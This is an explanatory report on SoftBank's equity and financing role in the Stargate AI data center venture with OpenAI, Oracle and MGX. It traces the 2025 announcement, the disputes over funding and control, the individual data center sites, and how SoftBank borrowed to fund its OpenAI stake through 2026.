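# SoftBank's lead equity role in the Stargate AI infrastructure venture

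## What SoftBank undertook in January 2025

Stargate LLC is an American joint venture created to build data centers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A data center is one or more buildings full of computer chips, with the power and cooling to run them. AI companies need very large ones to train new models and to answer users. Four companies announced the venture at the White House on 21 January 2025, with President Donald Trump beside them, and said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years. One of them, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, took on what the partners called "financial responsibility".

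OpenAI and its partners also use the name Stargate for data center projects that Stargate LLC neither owns nor runs, so a headline about a "Stargate site" may not be about the joint venture.

### The partners and the announcement

Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank Group in his twenties and still heads it. Its largest holdings include about 90% of the chip designer Arm. OpenAI, under its chief executive Sam Altman, is the venture's customer and one of its owners. Oracle, Larry Ellison's database and cloud company, joined as an investor and a builder of the computing system. MGX is an Abu Dhabi state fund that invests in AI.

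In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement by SoftBank and OpenAI, the partners wrote that they would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately" and intended to reach $500 billion over four years. SoftBank would have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. The technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. Construction had begun in Texas. The statement leaves SoftBank's commitment unclear because it gives no sum for any single partner, no split between equity and debt, and no definition of financial responsibility. The partners were still finalizing "definitive agreements".

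The name and some of the money predated the venture. Windows Central's *OpenAI unveils $500 billion Stargate project* cites 2024 reports that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to invest jointly in a $100 billion supercomputer, also called Stargate. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of data infrastructure since 2019. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up that exclusivity under the new arrangement but kept a right of first refusal when OpenAI wanted capacity elsewhere. Son had promised alongside Trump in December 2024 to invest $100 billion in the United States, and Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025) reported that Stargate would draw on that commitment.

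SoftBank explained its interest in the role more in terms of AI than of property. In *SoftBank Group Earnings*, Goto (2025) described the venture as a step toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which Son hopes to see within ten years. (Yoshimitsu Goto is SoftBank's chief financial officer, and most of what outsiders learned about the financing in early 2025 came from him.) SoftBank's equity in the joint venture is separate from its shares in OpenAI, on which it had spent $2 billion by February 2025, and from SB Energy, the American subsidiary through which it develops power plants and later began developing data centers of its own.

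### Equity, debt and project finance

Equity is money that owners put into a project, and debt is money that lenders put in for a promise of repayment with interest. Lenders are repaid first, so owners take the first losses if the project fails, but they keep the profit if it succeeds.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, and its owners put in $1 billion and borrow the other $9 billion. The owners then control an asset that cost ten times what they put in. Ignoring interest, they double their money if its value rises by a tenth, to $11 billion. If its value falls by a tenth, to $9 billion, they lose their entire stake, though the lenders can still be repaid in full.

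Project finance is a way of borrowing for one big asset at a time. The sponsors set up a separate company for each project, which takes out the loan and repays it from the project's own income. The loan is normally "non-recourse", meaning that if the income falls short, lenders can seize the project but cannot pursue the sponsors for the rest. Developers have financed pipelines and power plants this way for decades.

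At SoftBank's results briefing on 12 February 2025, Goto explained that Stargate would be financed site by site, in layers for investors with different appetites for risk, according to SoftBank's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Senior loans have the first claim on the income and earn the lowest return. Mezzanine debt and preferred equity rank below them, and the partners' ordinary equity ranks last. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Swings to a Loss Ahead of Big AI Bet With OpenAI* (2025) reported that the intended buyers of the debt were banks, insurers and pension funds.

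People familiar with the talks described two possible financing structures to Bloomberg, whose report The Edge Malaysia published as *SoftBank weighs debt-heavy financing in US$500b AI push* (2025). One had 10% ordinary equity, 20% preferred equity and mezzanine debt, and 70% senior debt. The other had 10% ordinary equity, 40% preferred equity and mezzanine debt, and 50% senior debt. Such proportions are common for pipelines and telecom networks, but few if any data center projects had carried so much debt.

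A bank can usually forecast what a pipeline's customers will pay, but Stargate's income would come from OpenAI, which was losing money. An analyst on the investor call asked Goto whether OpenAI would sign a usage guarantee, and whether the lack of one would force the partners to put in more equity. Goto answered that it was too early to discuss contracts and that SoftBank would look carefully at what lenders required (SoftBank, *FY24Q3 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2025). Nobody had yet asked lenders to sign, so the 10% was a hope about what they would accept.

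### The reported $19 billion

The best-known figure for SoftBank's share comes from the press, not from the joint announcement. The Information's *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* (2025) reported that Altman told colleagues the day after the White House event that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion. OpenAI would effectively hold 40% of the venture. SoftBank's 40% was an inference from Altman's remarks.

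The $19 billion figure comes from a single source, The Information's report of one man's remarks to his staff. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and SoftBank are reportedly putting $19B each into Stargate* (2025) and Reuters' *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate AI data center* both relied on that report. Neither OpenAI nor SoftBank had answered Reuters' request for comment when its story ran. Three weeks later, Goto told investors that the partners were still discussing the ratio of their equity contributions and had disclosed nothing.

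The retellings also differ on how much the two smaller partners, Oracle and MGX, would contribute. AFP's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025) gives about $7 billion "apiece", which brings the equity to $52 billion. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate* gives a combined $7 billion, which brings it to $45 billion. If $19 billion buys 40%, the total must be $47.5 billion. The combined reading falls $2.5 billion short of that, a gap the outside "limited partners" in AFP's account could fill. The "apiece" reading exceeds it, and $19 billion would then buy only about 37%. This slightly favors the $45 billion figure, though partners can agree on ownership shares that don't match their contributions, and all these figures are round.

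The $19 billion could be a share of the first $100 billion, of which it is 19%, or of the full $500 billion, of which it is 3.8%. Data Center Dynamics compared it with the first $100 billion and concluded that the partners still had to raise another $55 billion for that stage. But a total of $45 billion to $52 billion is also very close to 10% of $500 billion, the equity share that Bloomberg's sources described in February. If equity is 10%, the owners together owe $50 billion and a 40% owner owes $20 billion, close to the reported $19 billion. The table shows what a 40% owner would pay under the range that Goto gave.

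| Total spending | 40% owner's part if equity is 10% | 40% owner's part if equity is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| $500 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |

So the $19 billion probably makes more sense as SoftBank's equity for the whole four-year program than as its payment toward the first stage. In the report carried by The Edge Malaysia, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Sharon Chen similarly estimated that SoftBank might contribute less than $5 billion of the first $100 billion, and $15 billion to $20 billion of the total over four years.

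Evidence from early 2025 strongly suggests that SoftBank's "financial responsibility" meant finding others to fund the project and contributing a modest share itself, rather than paying for it all or covering whatever the others did not pay. Axios reported in the week of the announcement that part of the first $100 billion would be debt and that SoftBank's job was to raise it. Goto told the February briefing that SoftBank would contribute equity only, that the loans would be non-recourse, and that it would not advance the full amount while lenders decided. Asked what would happen if lenders held back, he said the partners should probably slow the project down. Asked whether the $500 billion was close to a commitment, he replied that it "is a plan" and might not be fully achieved.

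Goto was speaking to shareholders and creditors who worried about Son's very large bets, so he had reason to make SoftBank's exposure sound small, while the speakers at the White House had reason to make it sound large. But Goto's account is more specific, and he gave it in a setting where investors could hold him to it.

### Musk's objection and Goto's reply

Elon Musk attacked the financing within hours of the announcement. Musk was then an adviser to Trump. He also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and was suing OpenAI, which he had helped found. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on his social network X. He then added, without naming a source, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority."

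Altman replied that Musk was "wrong, as you surely know" and invited him to visit the first site, where work had already begun. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told Fox News that Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives. Trump shrugged off the quarrel and remarked that Musk "hates one of the people in the deal" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*).

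Musk was right that nobody had assembled the $100 billion. SoftBank held about $25 billion in cash at the end of September 2024, and Oracle had about $11 billion in cash and securities. OpenAI had raised only around $20 billion in its history, some of it as cloud computing credits, so a $19 billion commitment would have used nearly everything it had ever raised. As late as 11 February, Bloomberg's sources said SoftBank had not decided how to fund much of Stargate. Goto conceded the next day that the project had "not been fully started yet" and that the partners had not finalized its sites, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to start "immediately".

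Musk was wrong to treat SoftBank's cash as the test of whether Stargate could be funded. At the end of December SoftBank had ¥5 trillion in cash. Its policy is to hold enough to cover two years of bond repayments, then about ¥2.1 trillion, which left some ¥2.9 trillion free, or roughly $18 billion at the year-end exchange rate. It also owned Arm shares worth around $144 billion, against which it could borrow. A 40% share of the equity for the first $100 billion would have cost it $4 billion to $8 billion. SoftBank could therefore have paid its own part even if Musk's claim about "well under $10B" was true, and the missing money was the part due to come from lenders.

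Altman's answer was true as far as it went, but the site he meant was poor evidence that SoftBank had its money ready, because other companies owned and financed it. The site was in Abilene, Texas, where building had started well before the announcement. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI ramps up $500bn Stargate AI buildout despite investor concerns* (2025) reported in September that Oracle and the startup Crusoe had been at work there for more than a year. According to a press report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash, and the bank JPMorgan provided most of the debt through loans of $9.6 billion.

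Goto replied in February. He declined to respond to Musk emotionally and pointed to SoftBank's long experience with project finance. As an example, he said a project costing ¥1 trillion might need 10% to 20% of that in equity. At 10%, the four partners would share ¥100 billion, so SoftBank's part would be in the tens of billions of yen. (He divided by four for simplicity; a 40% owner would pay ¥40 billion.) His example answered the charge that SoftBank could not afford its role, but it did not show that anyone would lend the other 80% to 90%.

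There were reasons to doubt this. Goto put the whole project finance market at $350 billion to $380 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, and he suggested that Stargate might raise $100 billion from it. That is more than a quarter of a year's lending, and it would go to a new kind of asset with one unprofitable tenant. At Abilene, $5 billion of cash and $9.6 billion of loans put equity at about a third of the money, well above Goto's range. If every site needed that much, a 40% owner of a $500 billion program would have to contribute nearly $70 billion.

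In SoftBank's *FY24Q3 Investor Briefing Q&A* (2025), Goto agreed with a questioner that building the data centers was more likely to cause delay than financing them, and he named securing sites and obtaining permits as the critical steps. The joint venture later stalled, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*, the cause was that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank could not agree on who would control the sites.

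## What became of the joint venture and its sites

Stargate LLC does not appear to have built anything. OpenAI's data centers went ahead under separate agreements, each between OpenAI and one partner, and SoftBank now participates in them mostly through SB Energy, not the joint venture.

### From delay to "ahead of schedule"

In July 2025, six months after the White House event, the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not completed a deal for a single data center and had cut its near-term goal to one small facility by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. Bloomberg reported on 7 August that the project had not started and had raised none of the $500 billion. Bloomberg attributed the delay to market uncertainty, American trade policy and the valuations of AI hardware. Business Journal Daily reported that Goto conceded on a call that month that the rollout had been slow.

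On 23 September, however, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new sites and said they would secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, "ahead of schedule". (A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers measure big data centers by the power they can draw.) The schedule was for signing commitments, not finishing buildings. In the announcement, SoftBank (2025) and its partners described Stargate as "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform". Using the name this broadly let the partners report rapid progress while the joint venture itself had none to report.

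Most of the new capacity was Oracle's. Its three new sites, with a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene, could deliver more than 5.5 GW. The two SoftBank sites, at Lordstown in Ohio and Milam County in Texas, could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. That made SoftBank's share about a fifth of the "nearly 7 gigawatts" in the announcement. (The parts add up to slightly more than the total, which was also meant to include the original Abilene campus and projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, so it's best to read all of these figures as rough ceilings.)

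The partners missed even the target for commitments. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, reports that OpenAI ended 2025 short of the 10 GW it wanted from SoftBank and Oracle. OpenAI made up the difference through deals with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the chip companies AMD and Cerebras.

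### The dispute over control

On 22 February 2026 The Information reported that the joint venture had stalled. Three people involved said it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers, and they called it a "shelved idea". The next day the same reporter, Anissa Gardizy, wrote that people in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, had joked for a year that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the deals the companies have announced, each of which names a company other than the joint venture as the site's owner.

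The partners had fallen out over who would own and control the data centers, which OpenAI wanted to own. An owner decides who uses a building and keeps its value once the loans are repaid, and over many years owning can cost less than renting from a cloud provider. But an owner has to raise the money upfront. OpenAI tried to finance its own sites and failed because lenders would not back projects costing billions for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. Tom's Hardware noted that analysts were projecting OpenAI could run out of cash by mid-2027.

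Investors had raised the same weakness with Goto in February 2025. OpenAI's rent was not enough to persuade lenders when OpenAI was also the borrower. It needed a partner with other assets, and a partner that took on the financing would want to own what it financed. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet. Both accounts can be true, though the order of events suggests that OpenAI turned to partners after its first choice had failed.

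OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank separately. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity, a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years. The two companies share any savings and any extra costs from delays or budget overruns. SoftBank is not a party to that agreement.

The talks with SoftBank took longer. OpenAI had been planning a 1 GW data center in Texas on its own, but put it on hold while it negotiated with Oracle. When OpenAI returned to the site, it brought in SoftBank, and both companies wanted control. After a very long meeting at SoftBank's headquarters in Tokyo, they finally agreed that SoftBank would own and develop the site, while OpenAI would control the design and sign a long lease. SoftBank had meanwhile paused a planned $50 billion purchase of Switch, an established data center operator, because of regulatory obstacles. That left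 much of the work to SB Energy, whose experience was in power plants.

The partners do not seem to have dissolved Stargate LLC or given it any work since. When Tom's Hardware wrote in early 2026 that Stargate was "back on track", it was referring to the data centers that carry the name. The joint venture is not the owner, builder or tenant at any of the four sites below.

| Site | Owner | Builder | Tenant | Planned capacity | Running |
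|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, Blue Owl and a third investor | Crusoe | Oracle, which serves OpenAI | About 1.2 GW, with a possible 0.6 GW more | At least part |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SB Energy | OpenAI | 1.2 GW as announced, about 0.75 GW in later figures | None |
| Lordstown, Ohio | A SoftBank affiliate | SoftBank | OpenAI, as user | Perhaps 0.2 to 0.3 GW | None as of August 2026 |
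| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy | OpenAI | 10 GW in total, 8 GW for computing | None |

### Abilene and Milam County

SoftBank contributed little to the Abilene site. Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure own it and lease it to Oracle. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and by September OpenAI was using them for early training runs and for inference (running finished models to answer users). The site's lenders were counting on rent from Oracle, a large and established company, and not directly from OpenAI. That probably helps explain why they lent when OpenAI could not borrow for sites of its own.

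OpenAI and SoftBank applied the Tokyo compromise in Milam County, northeast of Austin, where builders broke ground in October 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI chose SB Energy to build and operate a 1.2 GW data center there, and OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy (OpenAI, 2026). None of that money went into Stargate LLC. The investment gave OpenAI a small stake in its landlord. Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised SoftBank, described the wider partnership as "non-exclusive", which leaves OpenAI free to take its designs to other developers.

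The size of the Milam project has since become less certain. SB Energy filed to go public in 2026, and a summary of the filing by the financial data service Quartr puts Milam at 753 megawatts of IT capacity. IT capacity counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment, so a data center's total, which includes cooling and conversion losses, is always higher. But a total of 1.2 GW would be nearly 60% above Milam's IT capacity, while Pike County's total is only 25% above its own. SB Energy's website also lists "~750MW" as Milam's total capacity, beside a total of 10 GW for Pike County. It is unclear from the public figures whether the plan has shrunk by a third or more since January or the company is quoting only the part it has started.

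SB Energy expects its first data center revenue to come from Cosmos, a 50-megawatt site in Travis County, Texas, rather than from Milam, according to the prospectus passages quoted in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). The customer at Cosmos is SB Energy's parent, SoftBank, so the rent will show little about whether outside customers can pay.

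### Lordstown

Lordstown was always a modest project. The site is a 6.2-million-square-foot car factory that General Motors closed in 2019. In August 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn sold it, with its equipment, to Crescent Dune, a SoftBank affiliate, for $375 million. County records checked by Business Journal Daily list $88 million of that for the building and nearly 600 acres of land, and date the transfer to 24 September.

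Foxconn stayed on to run the plant. Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank acquires Foxconn's Ohio facility to build Stargate AI servers* reported that Foxconn planned to refit the factory to make AI servers and other equipment for Stargate sites, while SoftBank built a data center on part of the property. SoftBank's spokesperson discussed the data center plan with Business Journal Daily, which described it as limited in scope for a complex of that size. The Vindicator (2025), a local newspaper, reported that SoftBank had broken ground on the data center and expected to open it in 2026.

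Lordstown will probably miss that date. *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the site through satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. The images showed land clearing in October 2025 and no visible new construction in February 2026. By the end of July, a building was going up and most of its roof was in place. Nothing was running as of August, and Epoch AI projected 214 megawatts of IT capacity by March 2027, at a cost of $8.1 billion. Epoch AI had to infer the site's total capacity, about 300 megawatts, by subtracting Milam's 1.2 GW from the 1.5 GW that the partners had announced for both sites. If Milam's actual capacity is lower, the Lordstown estimate is wrong.

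In October 2026 a claim spread that SoftBank had abandoned Lordstown. The claim warrants a lot of caution. *SoftBank pulls the plug on Lordstown's giant data center dream* (Mark, 2026), published on an investment blog, repeated an X user's post and added no reporting. According to the X post, OpenAI told county officials that it had cancelled a "multi-gigawatt data center", but the post then refers to a written admission by SoftBank to the village. Nobody had announced a multi-gigawatt data center at Lordstown. SoftBank may have told officials that it had no plans for a full-scale data center, roughly what its spokesperson had said a year earlier, and the user may have mistaken this for a cancellation.

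Local coverage since then neither confirms nor rules out the claim. The Vindicator's *Lordstown officials hail court decision on data centers* (2026) reported in November that the Ohio Supreme Court had unanimously backed the village against another developer, Bristolville 25, which wanted to build a large data center despite a local moratorium. The article does not mention SoftBank. The village's solicitor advised the council to extend the moratorium into 2027 while it finishes its zoning rules. If SoftBank wanted to build something much bigger at Lordstown, it would probably have to wait for those rules.

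### Pike County

The Pike County site in southern Ohio is far larger than anything else SoftBank has planned for OpenAI. It is next to the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the US government enriched uranium during the Cold War. Son and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke at a groundbreaking there on 20 March 2026, the day the Department of Energy announced a 10 GW data center and up to 10 GW of new power generation (Newsday, 2026).

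Sources disagree about who owns the land for the southern Ohio project. WYSU's *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio* (2026) placed the whole project on Department of Energy land. But SB Energy, the developer, described the data center site in a notice to the federal permitting council as about 2,700 acres of private land next to the department's property. The notice is better evidence for the data center, though parts of the power project may well be on federal land.

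On 17 August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for the campus, which SB Energy will build, own and operate. SB Energy will supply the buildings, power and cooling, and OpenAI must provide the servers and chips. The chips are a large part of the cost. The Wall Street Journal had put the project's total cost, including chips, at more than $500 billion, so this one campus could cost as much as the entire program announced in January 2025. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee part of the financing.

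A long lease gives SB Energy an income it can borrow against and gives OpenAI a place to install several generations of chips. It also ties the value of the campus to OpenAI's ability to pay rent into the 2040s. Construction should run through 2032, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The four-year period the partners announced at the White House ends in January 2029, when most of the Pike County campus will still be under construction even if work stays on schedule.

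The figures of 10 GW and 8 GW most likely describe the same campus measured in two ways. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes a "10 GW data center" at which OpenAI will be the customer for "8 IT-GW". On this reading, the chips and servers use 8 GW, and the other 2 GW covers cooling, losses and other equipment. The extra 25% is plausible because OpenAI plans to cool the campus with air, which uses less water than evaporative cooling but more electricity.

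OpenAI has probably leased all of the computing capacity now planned. The lawyers measure the lease specifically in IT capacity, and AFP reports in *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* (Digital Journal, 2026) that the whole data center could eventually reach 8 GW. Forster's (2026) local report, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, describes OpenAI as leasing "most" of the site. This could instead suggest that OpenAI has rented four fifths of the campus and SB Energy can rent out the rest.

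Under a trade deal with the United States, Japan pledged to invest $33 billion in a natural gas plant, which SB Energy will build and which will mostly power the campus. The US government controls the power, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick has a say in who gets it, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in July. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) carried the report, which Reuters could not immediately verify. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also been talking to Lutnick about the site. If the account is right, OpenAI had to win over the Commerce Department as well as its landlord, and SoftBank's subsidiary will own the data center without controlling its electricity.

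SoftBank took a $3.7 billion loss in November 2026 on gas turbine orders it had cancelled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. The company said the write-down was unrelated to the Ohio project, Eastmoney reported in *软银：37亿美元数据中心资产减记与俄亥俄州项目无关* (2026).

### How much depends on SoftBank

The table compares SoftBank's sites with those OpenAI has developed through Oracle. It leaves out the capacity OpenAI rents from other cloud companies. The comparison is approximate because most of the announced figures are totals, while SB Energy counts its contracts in IT capacity.

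| Stage | SoftBank's sites | Oracle's sites |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 11.5 GW | About 5.5 GW, plus the original Abilene campus |
| Contracted | 8.8 GW of IT capacity | Up to 4.5 GW, plus the original Abilene campus |
| Under construction | About 1 GW of IT capacity | No comparable total |
| Running | None | At least part of Abilene |

SoftBank accounts for somewhat under two thirds of the announced capacity and a similar share of the contracted capacity. Almost all of SoftBank's capacity is at Pike County. Without that site, its share of the announced capacity falls to about a fifth, and its contracted capacity drops from 8.8 GW to 0.8 GW. Despite the groundbreaking in March, SB Energy's filing lists all 8 GW there as contracted but not yet under construction.

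The 1 GW under construction consists of Milam, Cosmos and Epoch AI's estimate for Lordstown, assuming SoftBank has not dropped that site. None of SB Energy's data centers was operating when it filed, so the computing power OpenAI had gained from Stargate by then came from sites that SoftBank neither owned nor built. SB Energy still promises "multi-gigawatts of data centers by 2027" on its website. The company seems very unlikely to meet that date, since it has less than 1 GW of its own capacity under construction and the first part of Pike County is due in 2028.

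## How SoftBank has raised the money

SoftBank has spent far more on shares in OpenAI than on data centers. It has paid for those shares partly by selling other investments and, in 2026, mostly by borrowing.

### Where the money went

By February 2026, SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI for an 11% stake, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That month it committed another $30 billion as part of a $122 billion funding round. It paid this in $10 billion installments in April, July and October. SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) puts the total investment at $64.6 billion and the final stake at about 13%.

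SoftBank's last $30 billion added only about two percentage points to its stake in OpenAI because the company had become so expensive. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money came in, so $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company after the investment. The other investors' new shares also diluted SoftBank's existing 11% stake to a little over 9%.

SoftBank's spending on American power and data centers is smaller but growing fast. It put $500 million into SB Energy in January and spent $6.0 billion on power and data center assets between April and June 2026. Silver Bands 7, a subsidiary that buys power equipment for the data centers, had paid suppliers $9.48 billion by the end of September, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a Japanese news site's summary of SoftBank's filing. That total probably overlaps with the $6.0 billion.

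SoftBank's subsidiary Energy Global, which accounts for the data center leases, has also granted tenants warrants, which are rights to buy its shares on set terms, as an incentive to sign. By June 2026 SoftBank valued this obligation at ¥1.05 trillion, or about $6.5 billion. The recipient is probably OpenAI, which has leased nearly all of SB Energy's contracted capacity. If so, OpenAI gets back part of the value its rent brings to SB Energy.

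SoftBank's main accounts show no sign of a large payment into Stargate LLC. The balance sheet and income statement in SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, have no line for the joint venture. Companies normally record a 40% stake in a joint venture under "investments accounted for using the equity method". All SoftBank's holdings under that heading totalled ¥739 billion ($4.6 billion), up only about $1.5 billion during the year. SoftBank could have recorded a stake elsewhere, such as in one of its funds. But it very probably had not paid in anything close to the $19 billion that Altman reportedly mentioned to his staff, and it may have paid nothing.

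### Selling assets and borrowing

In March 2026 SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, mainly to pay for the new OpenAI shares. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term funding. More than 30 financial institutions took part. SoftBank drew $30 billion, repaid all of it by 15 September and cancelled the undrawn $10 billion. Much of the money for the repayment came from other borrowing.

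| Source of money | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of all its Nvidia shares | $5.83 billion | October 2025 |
| New bonds | About $25 billion | April to September 2026 |
| Loan secured on OpenAI shares | $10 billion | August 2026 |
| Term loan | $11.87 billion | September 2026 |
| Advance payment for its Intel shares | $7.35 billion | By mid-September 2026 |
| Margin loan secured on Arm shares | About $25 billion in total | Includes $5 billion added by mid-September 2026 |

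Selling shares creates no debt, but SoftBank can only do it once and gives up any later gains. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reported that some of the Nvidia money would go to OpenAI. With Intel, SoftBank used a forward contract, under which a buyer pays now and settles for the shares later. Intel's price then rose, and SoftBank recorded a loss of ¥322 billion, about $2 billion, on the contract. (It still made more than ¥1 trillion on the Intel shares themselves over the half-year.)

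Bonds and term loans do not depend on any one share price, but SoftBank has to repay or refinance them on fixed dates. In June 2026 it had ¥1.5 trillion of bonds to redeem over the next two years and ¥2.9 trillion over the two years after that. Its policy is to hold enough cash for two years of redemptions, which leaves the later ¥2.9 trillion uncovered. By September it held ¥5.0 trillion in cash, so it has no immediate difficulty repaying its bonds. It will still need investors to buy its bonds in 2028 and 2029, when most of the Ohio campus will be unfinished.

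A margin loan is secured on shares, and if their price falls far enough, the borrower must add collateral or repay early. SoftBank's Arm loan looks safe from such a demand. In June SoftBank owed ¥3.2 trillion against Arm shares worth ¥53.1 trillion, though it had pledged only some of them. According to its August slides, SoftBank set the thresholds at roughly 20% to 40% of the collateral's starting value, so the shares would have to lose at least 60% of that value to reach one. The loan is also non-recourse, so the lenders can claim only the pledged shares. SoftBank would still have a strong reason to add collateral, since Arm is its most valuable holding.

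OpenAI shares make worse collateral than Arm shares. Arm trades on a stock exchange, so a lender can see what its shares are worth each day and sell them quickly. OpenAI is private, and its price changes only when there is a new deal or estimate. Talks on the OpenAI loan stalled until SoftBank added a corporate guarantee. The guarantee lets lenders seek repayment from SoftBank itself if the shares do not cover the debt, so SoftBank lacks the main protection it has on its Arm loan. The lenders' desire for a guarantee suggests they had serious doubts about how much they could get for a large block of OpenAI shares in a bad market.

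### How much debt SoftBank can carry

SoftBank judges its debt by its loan-to-value ratio, or LTV, which is its net debt (debt minus cash) divided by the value of its holdings. Its policy is to stay below 25% in normal conditions and below 35% even in an emergency. The ratio was 17.0% in March 2026, 13.0% in June and 15.9% at the end of September, the latest figure. The next day, SoftBank made its last payment to OpenAI, of $10 billion, from cash it had already raised. By a rough calculation, that payment alone would have lifted the ratio to nearly 18%.

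The ratio rises when SoftBank borrows more or when its holdings lose value. Suppose SoftBank has net debt of $16 and holdings worth $100, with $60 in Arm, $20 in OpenAI and $20 in everything else. These proportions are close to the real ones in mid-2026.

| What happens | Value of holdings | LTV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | 16% |
| OpenAI loses half its value | $90 | 18% |
| Arm loses half its value | $70 | 23% |
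| Both lose half their value | $60 | 27% |
| Everything loses half its value | $50 | 32% |

So SoftBank could get through a very bad year for OpenAI without breaking its own rule, as long as Arm's share price held up. A fall in Arm's shares would hurt SoftBank much more. They dropped 23% between 30 June and 5 August 2026, from about $355 to $275, and SoftBank's net asset value (its holdings minus its net debt) fell from ¥72.3 trillion to ¥58.3 trillion over the same period.

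SoftBank's way of calculating LTV also makes its debt look smaller. It subtracts loans secured on Arm and other listed shares from both its debt and its holdings, and it counts only half of certain bonds that resemble equity. Without those adjustments, the June ratio would have been about 18.5% instead of 13.0%. Excluding the Arm loan is defensible because it is non-recourse. The OpenAI loan is harder to classify because SoftBank borrowed the money through Vision Fund 2, which holds its OpenAI shares. SoftBank normally leaves the fund's debts out of the calculation, but a guarantee can make it liable for them.

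### Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus

SB Energy plans to borrow against the 20 years of rent that OpenAI has agreed to pay at Pike County. But OpenAI lacks an investment-grade credit rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. In 2025, Stargate's partners had hoped to attract insurers and pension funds, many of which can hold little or no debt below that grade. A backstop, a third party's promise to pay if the tenant cannot, lets lenders rely on a financially stronger company instead.

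SoftBank was poorly placed to make that promise itself because S&P rates it BB+, one step below investment grade. The Japanese agency JCR rates it higher, at A, but with a negative outlook. Nvidia has a much stronger balance sheet and a direct interest in the campus, because OpenAI will have to fill the buildings with chips.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion. Nvidia agreed to guarantee $105 billion. The Journal estimated that the whole campus, chips included, would cost more than $500 billion, so the guarantee covers about a fifth of the cost at most. That could be enough to build the first stages. For the rest, SB Energy and OpenAI will have to find lenders who accept OpenAI's credit, find another guarantor, or put in more equity.

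The guarantee also ties together companies that already depended on one another. Nvidia is backing a customer that needs the kind of chips it sells, while SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, which pays rent to a SoftBank subsidiary that it partly owns. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England had called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The Ohio campus fits that description. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, Nvidia would owe money on the guarantee just as it lost sales to a major customer, and SoftBank would lose rental income as its OpenAI shares fell in value.

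### The loss of November 2026

SoftBank lost ¥1.115 trillion, about $7.0 billion, between July and September 2026. Analysts had expected a small profit. It was SoftBank's first quarterly loss in nearly two years, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026), a Dow Jones report. Falls in the value of some of its investments, such as the online retailer Coupang, contributed to the loss.

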